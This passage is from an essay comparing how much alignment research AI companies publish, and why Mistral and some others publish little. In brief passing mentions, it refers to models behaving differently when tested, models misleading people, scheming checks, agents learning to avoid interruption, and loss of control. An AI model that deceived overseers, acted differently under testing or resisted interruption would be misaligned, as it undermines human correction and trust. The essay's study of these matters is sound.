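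Mistral could reply that other open models already give attackers similar help. Mistral itself says that Chinese open-weight models score higher than Large 4 on a general capability index, so keeping Large 4 closed might achieve little. This reply is good for most uses of the model but weaker for cyberattacks, because Mensch said at the launch that Large 4 beats the Chinese models "on certain aspects, including cyber".

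Mistral's conduct also suggests that it doesn't leave all responsibility for harm to deployers. It trained the model to refuse malicious requests and held back the weights until the security tests were finished. Both steps make sense only if the developer is responsible for some foreseeable harms.

The argument has a larger gap for alignment. A bank can write a rule against giving investment advice because it knows what advice it wants to prevent, but no rule it writes will reveal whether a model behaves differently when tested, and it probably has no staff who could find out. Mistral is the obvious company to investigate this, because it has the model's training records and can repeat the training with changes.

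Outsiders can do some of this work, but Mistral makes it harder by keeping its methods secret. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for disclosing how it acquires training data, and quotes Mistral's statement that it keeps its datasets and "training logic" proprietary. A researcher who finds that a Mistral model misleads people can study how it does so, but will struggle to learn which part of the training caused it.

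Mistral's complaint about the index is partly justified. One of the 37 indicators is about protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, which is very difficult for any company that releases weights. Axios also notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of action against extreme risks, so they were unlikely to be generous to a company that dismisses those risks. But the institute credits open weights for giving researchers deep access to models. Alibaba, which also releases weights, received a D-minus and has four publications in the FLI count. Mistral could have published a safety framework or answered the institute's survey while still releasing its weights.

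### Staff and money

Mistral had 350 employees in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Mistral AI*. The company was even smaller in February 2024, when Mensch said, "We want to be the most capital-efficient company in the world of AI," as quoted by the private-company research firm Contrary Research. A company with that aim is unlikely to pay for research that improves neither its models nor its sales.

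Mistral's size now explains less of why it publishes little alignment research. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and another €3 billion a year later, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. It trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's advanced chips in its own data centres. Five alignment researchers would have made up about 1.4 per cent of its staff in 2025, and they could have begun with small models, as Chen and colleagues did. Anthropic was publishing alignment research when it had fewer employees than Mistral had in 2025.

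Mistral has also staffed research in several other new areas. Its news page for 2026 lists a model that steers robots, a system that writes formal mathematical proofs, and new speech models. In May 2026 Emmi, a start-up that uses AI to predict how physical systems behave, joined Mistral, and within days Mistral was promoting its published research on the subject. All of this work could lead to products for industrial customers. Mistral can evidently support a specialist research group when it sees a use for one.

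Mistral's origins may also have mattered. Its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta (heise online's *Mistral 3*), and by January 2024 it had hired more than half of the team behind Meta's original LLaMA model, according to Contrary Research. Those recruits knew how to build efficient language models, but they came from a part of Meta where, as far as the public record shows, nobody's job was alignment. Mistral therefore began without the few experienced alignment researchers who tend to attract others.

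### Customers who want control

Mistral sells to businesses and governments that don't want to depend on American or Chinese providers. These customers want to run a model on their own machines, under their own rules, and to keep using it if a foreign supplier withdraws. Mistral has worked with Helsing, a German defence company, and with a Singaporean state agency on models for robots, cybersecurity and fire safety. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the companies seeking defence partnerships.

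Both of Mistral's filters suit this business. Mistral launched the moderation service as something customers could adapt, and it built Shieldstral on Forge, the platform it sells to companies that want to train their own models. It mentions Forge in the announcement and praises it. As at Amazon, the published research helps to sell a product.

The open-weights explanation fits Mistral less well than Meta. If it held, a developer that releases open models would also publish filters for other people to run, as Meta did within months of releasing Llama 2. Mistral released its first open model in September 2023 but no open-weights filter of comparable importance until August 2026. Its 2024 classifier was an online service. Mistral therefore believed in open weights but, for almost three years, published very little for the people who used them.

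One might expect defence customers to want alignment research more than anyone, because an army that gives a model control of equipment needs to know whether it will still follow instructions when nobody is supervising it. Either these customers haven't asked Mistral for such evidence, or they get it privately. Private testing is plausible in defence, but it wouldn't help researchers elsewhere.

### What European law asks for

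Mistral is the only one of the five companies based in the European Union, which has the most detailed law on general-purpose AI. If regulation leads companies to publish safety research, the effect should be visible at Mistral.

Like xAI, Mistral promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral still hadn't done so by June 2026. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, appeared in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

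The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. They include a standard form on which a provider documents its model. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". For those models, the Future of Life Institute describes duties such as these:

| What the company must do | Who receives it |
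|---|---|
| Report on the model's behaviour, risks, tests and safeguards, and justify going ahead | The EU's AI Office |
| Keep records of the model's design, tests and main risk decisions for at least ten years | The AI Office, on request |
| Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks until resolved | The relevant authorities |

A company could carry out all these duties carefully without publishing a research paper. The reports go mainly to officials and could repeat standard tests that others invented, as much of Meta's Muse Spark report did. The code makes a company learn more about its own model, which is valuable, but gives it little reason to develop new methods or share them.

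Mistral may not have had to follow the safety chapter until recently. Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its parameters at a time, so by the usual rule of thumb it would cross the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations after training on about 32 trillion tokens (word fragments). That amount is plausible for a model of this size, but it is hard to check because Mistral is secretive about its training. news.at found nothing in the company's documents about how the law classifies Large 4.

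The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in 2026 and will gain it for older ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). If Large 4 falls under the safety chapter, Mistral will have to assess it for loss of control, regardless of Mensch's views on that risk.

Signing the code seems to have had little effect on publication so far. Mistral signed every chapter but still had no public framework almost a year after the code appeared, while Meta, which didn't sign, published a long report on Muse Spark. Meta also faced California's disclosure law and had more powerful models, which may explain some of the difference.

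### Why Mistral publishes so little

The explanation that leaders dismiss catastrophic risk fits Mistral better than it fits any of the other four companies. A company with such leaders would likely do little research on alignment or catastrophic misuse but still do ordinary work on harmful content, which is roughly what Mistral did until Large 4. Its small budget is also a good explanation for the first two years. After that, Mistral had the money but chose to spend it on other research, and its customers gave it no obvious reason to choose differently.

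Mensch's beliefs are hard to separate from his company's interests, however. Mistral sells models that customers can download and change, and it would lose a lot if governments decided that releasing powerful weights was too dangerous. He has run the company since it began and his views have changed little, so Mistral has had no period under a more worried leader to compare. Political persuasion does worry him, and Mistral's lack of research on it suggests that a more worried chief executive with the same customers might not have published much more.

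## Companies with similar features and different research output

Neither a cloud business nor open weights are enough to stop a company from publishing alignment research. Google sells cloud services and guardrails, as Amazon and Microsoft do, yet its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has 40 publications in the FLI count. Alibaba runs a cloud business and releases its models' weights, and it has four publications. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release weights and have none. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, has 46, more than any other company.

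### Selling to businesses

Google also resembles Amazon in selling access to Anthropic's Claude models and owning part of Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion. If a stake in Anthropic made a company's own alignment research unnecessary, Google would have as much reason as Amazon to go without it. But Google DeepMind's alignment research began years before Anthropic existed, and a company may keep a team that it wouldn't start today.

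Anthropic is harder to explain if customers determine what a company researches. Around 80 per cent of its revenue comes from business products, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. These customer numbers come from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, described as the first full disclosure of its finances.

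| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Publications in the FLI count |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 7 |
| 2024 | $386 million | 11 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 20 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 8 (January to May) |

Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's revenue grew more than a hundredfold and its publications almost threefold. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 14 times higher than a year earlier, while publications continued at about the 2025 pace. Serving thousands of businesses evidently didn't crowd out the research. Customers didn't pay for all of it, though, since Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 and needed investors' money to cover the loss.

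OpenAI sells to consumers and businesses, and has 28 publications. It told the Future of Life Institute that in December 2025 it also started a blog for alignment research in progress. The blog's subjects include training agents to report their own misbehaviour and finding unknown kinds of misalignment in real-world use. Research on real-world use is easier for a company with many users, so a large consumer business can help alignment researchers.

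The comparison shows only that selling to businesses is not enough to explain a lack of alignment papers. Customers could still influence research at Amazon, because a company with no alignment researchers may never find a business reason to hire any, even though one that already has them may keep them as its sales grow.

### Open weights at Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai

Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral built their reputations on open weights, and together they account for 13 of the 127 publications in the FLI count. The three companies with the most publications keep their leading models closed. The pattern is strong, but the five open developers also tended to start later or have weaker models than those three, and either could explain the difference in publications.

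OpenAI usually keeps its models' weights closed, but its one recent exception shows that releasing weights can even lead to more safety research. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and published a paper on the results. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it did no such fine-tuning for GPT-5.5, a closed model. The paper was about misuse rather than alignment, but OpenAI had safety researchers available to write it.

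Alibaba has a cloud business and releases open weights, which are two of the usual explanations for publishing little, but its four publications are more than DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral and xAI have combined. The institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Alibaba divides safety work between the team that makes its Qwen models and a company-wide security team, so at least some of the people training the models are responsible for safety. However, the institute found no public strategy for keeping more advanced AI under control.

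Z.ai has no publications in the count, but it reports some internal work related to alignment. In its answers to the institute's survey, it says that models used by its own staff must meet formal requirements on scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). Z.ai says it checks staff use for unexpected attempts by its models to act in the real world. It also says it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence controllable, which it hasn't published because the field is changing quickly and solutions are uncertain. Outsiders can't check most of this, but if it is accurate, a company can do some alignment work without having any publications in the count.

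DeepSeek supports outside research without publishing its own. Besides finished models, it releases checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. A researcher who finds that the finished model misleads people can test earlier copies to see when the behaviour appeared. Mistral is secretive about its training, which makes this kind of study difficult.

All three Chinese companies operate under the same government, whose 2025 AI safety guidance calls for strict prevention of loss of control. The guidance is not binding, and the companies' publication records differ. Alibaba's size is a simpler explanation for its lead, since a company with many researchers is more likely to produce a few papers on almost any subject. A difference of four papers is also too small to support a detailed theory.

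### How the work began at DeepMind

DeepMind's founders were discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before the company had a chatbot. Shane Legg, who started it in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century" and put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. TIME reported that he often raised the risks of artificial general intelligence with job applicants to see how they reacted. This would have put off some candidates and attracted others who took the problem seriously.

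Concern about safety also affected the sale of the company to Google in January 2014. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised an ethics and safety board. He added that he wasn't privy to the negotiations. The board was a poor substitute for research, however. Three years later, DeepMind still refused to say who was on it or what it discussed, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

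In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published a paper on how to interrupt an AI agent safely. An agent that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong proposed a way to keep certain agents from learning anything from the interruptions. Hassabis and Legg promoted the paper in pinned tweets, according to the institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*.

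Around the end of that year, Victoria Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega joined DeepMind's AI safety group. Business Insider couldn't establish when the group had formed. Leike said on his website that he studied how to design a good objective for an AI agent and how to give it incentives to act in people's interests, which is alignment research by almost any definition. DeepMind was then known for mastering the board game Go, and had helped Google cut its electricity bill. It was therefore doing alignment research before it had a large business of its own, though it already had a very rich owner.

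### How the work began at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit, and early on it approached Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes the resulting grant of $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and took joint responsibility for overseeing its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

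Two researchers already at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy. Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method developers later used to make chatbots helpful. So more than five years before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI had prominent alignment researchers and a director who wanted more of their work.

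OpenAI's early views also weaken the idea that a belief in openness discourages alignment research. At its launch, OpenAI emphasised distributing AI broadly, which Open Philanthropy thought might be the wrong way to reduce risk. OpenAI later moved towards Open Philanthropy's view. It was hiring people to study alignment at about the same time as it was debating how open to be.

Open Philanthropy's favourable judgement of OpenAI's leaders deserves some caution, because Amodei and Christiano shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships are also evidence of how the field grew. Many people who cared about alignment knew one another, so a laboratory that employed a few of them had easy access to others.

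Anthropic came out of this group in 2021, when Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI researchers founded it. According to Open Philanthropy, Dario Amodei had helped review applications for an AI safety grant programme years earlier. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it originated as "a safety research lab". Unlike DeepMind, it didn't have to persuade an existing organisation to add alignment research. It now has separate teams for alignment science, interpretability, testing for dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. Its founders planned to sell to businesses, but revenue was only $41 million in 2023, when the company had seven publications in the FLI count.

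### Founders' beliefs and early hiring

All three companies had founders who worried about large-scale risks, and all three began alignment research before they had large revenue from AI products. Two of the founders later worked elsewhere with different results, so a founder's worry may not be enough to produce alignment research.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, and both still speak about AI as a serious danger. Yet Musk's xAI has no publications in the count, and the superintelligence team Suleyman set up at Microsoft in late 2025 has so far published more about refusals and jailbreaks than about deception. OpenAI and DeepMind each had a group of people who wanted to do alignment research themselves, which xAI and Microsoft's team apparently lacked at first. A founder's concern seems to matter most when it leads to hiring such people early. Suleyman's team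 is new, so it is weaker evidence than xAI.

DeepMind's history is also a reason not to judge young companies too quickly. The first clear evidence of its safety group appeared about six years after the company was founded. In 2011 Legg thought abstract analysis of safety would be shaky until researchers understood how human-level AI would work. xAI and Mistral were only three years old in 2026, but they have less excuse for waiting than DeepMind had, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in real models.

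Existing alignment groups help to train and attract new researchers. The Future of Life Institute found that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mentor newcomers through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Anthropic also runs its own four-month fellowships. The institute found no formal mentoring programme at Meta, xAI, Mistral or the three Chinese companies. Newcomers are therefore likely to learn the field from someone at one of the three leading companies and to look for a job there.

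OpenAI's record suggests that such a group can survive serious staff losses. OpenAI lost Leike, John Schulman and its superalignment team in 2024, but still had nine publications in 2025, compared with 12 the year before.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have kept up their alignment research better than their promises to pause. In the first version of its frontier safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause deployment or development if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. In the second version, it said only that its response might involve a pause, and in the third it dropped the commitment. Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, and it also dropped that promise. Publishing papers costs far less than halting a model, so a long list of alignment papers is weak evidence that a company would accept large losses for safety.

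### Alignment research that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how hard it is to separate commercial motives from safety ones. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This gives alignment researchers a way to teach a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, and it makes a chatbot more useful to customers such as banks.

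Anthropic's constitutional AI replaces some human judges with a model that checks answers against a written set of principles. Delaney and colleagues group it with attempts to supervise models whose work people can't easily judge. But it also reduces the human labour needed, and a developer can revise the model's intended behaviour by changing the text and retraining. All of this would be useful even to a company that wasn't worried about catastrophe.

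Some alignment research may be gaining commercial value. Anthropic wants to sell systems that complete long professional tasks independently, according to The Tribune. A customer who gives an agent a week of accounting work needs some assurance that the agent did it properly, and may not have time to check every step. Scalable oversight is the study of this problem. A company that solved it would reduce the risk of losing control of a model and have a better product.

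Reputation gives companies another reason to publish. Delaney and colleagues argue that a good safety record probably makes it easier to attract customers and talented staff. If so, Anthropic's research may help sell Claude even when it doesn't improve the model. The benefit has limits because, as Anthropic warns investors, customers could switch to cheaper models or open-source alternatives.

These incentives weaken the argument that Anthropic does alignment research out of conviction while Amazon builds guardrails for profit, but the companies still differ. Anthropic's fellowships include work on model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. Delaney and colleagues thought companies had little commercial reason to build them, so Anthropic's support for this work suggests that its founders' concerns still have some influence. It is harder to explain why Microsoft and Amazon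 haven't published more of the alignment research that could improve their own products.

### What a comparison of eleven companies can bear

Adding these six companies to the original five gives 11 cases, but they aren't independent. Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn, and Amodei moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. These are the three companies that publish the most, and their overlap in researchers makes them closer to one confirmation of a theory than to three.

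The Future of Life Institute, which published the count, comes from the same community. Its founders include Krakovna, who later joined DeepMind's safety group, and Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. There is no sign that this distorted the totals, and Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list separately. But people who agree on which problems matter may also agree on which papers count, and researchers elsewhere may describe similar work in different terms.

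A single overlooked list of papers could change one of these comparisons. For example, if a page listing five more DeepSeek papers turned up, DeepSeek would move ahead of Alibaba.

Some of the companies' features may also share a cause. People who expected human-level AI early had reason to start ambitious laboratories and to worry about where those laboratories were heading. That expectation could explain both why DeepMind and OpenAI reached the frontier and why they hired alignment researchers. Their records therefore can't show whether being at the frontier leads a company to study alignment.

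Two of the usual explanations are hard to tell apart in Alibaba's case. If its research follows its cloud business, it should publish mostly on filters and attacks that matter to paying customers. If its research follows from a belief in open weights, it should publish filters and tests for others to run. Either way, it should publish only a few papers on alignment. Four Alibaba publications fit both explanations equally well. Better evidence would come if Alibaba changed one feature and kept the other, for instance by closing its leading models while still selling cloud services. If it then published more papers on how those models behave, that would favour the open-weights explanation, provided that it hadn't also hired alignment researchers in the same year.
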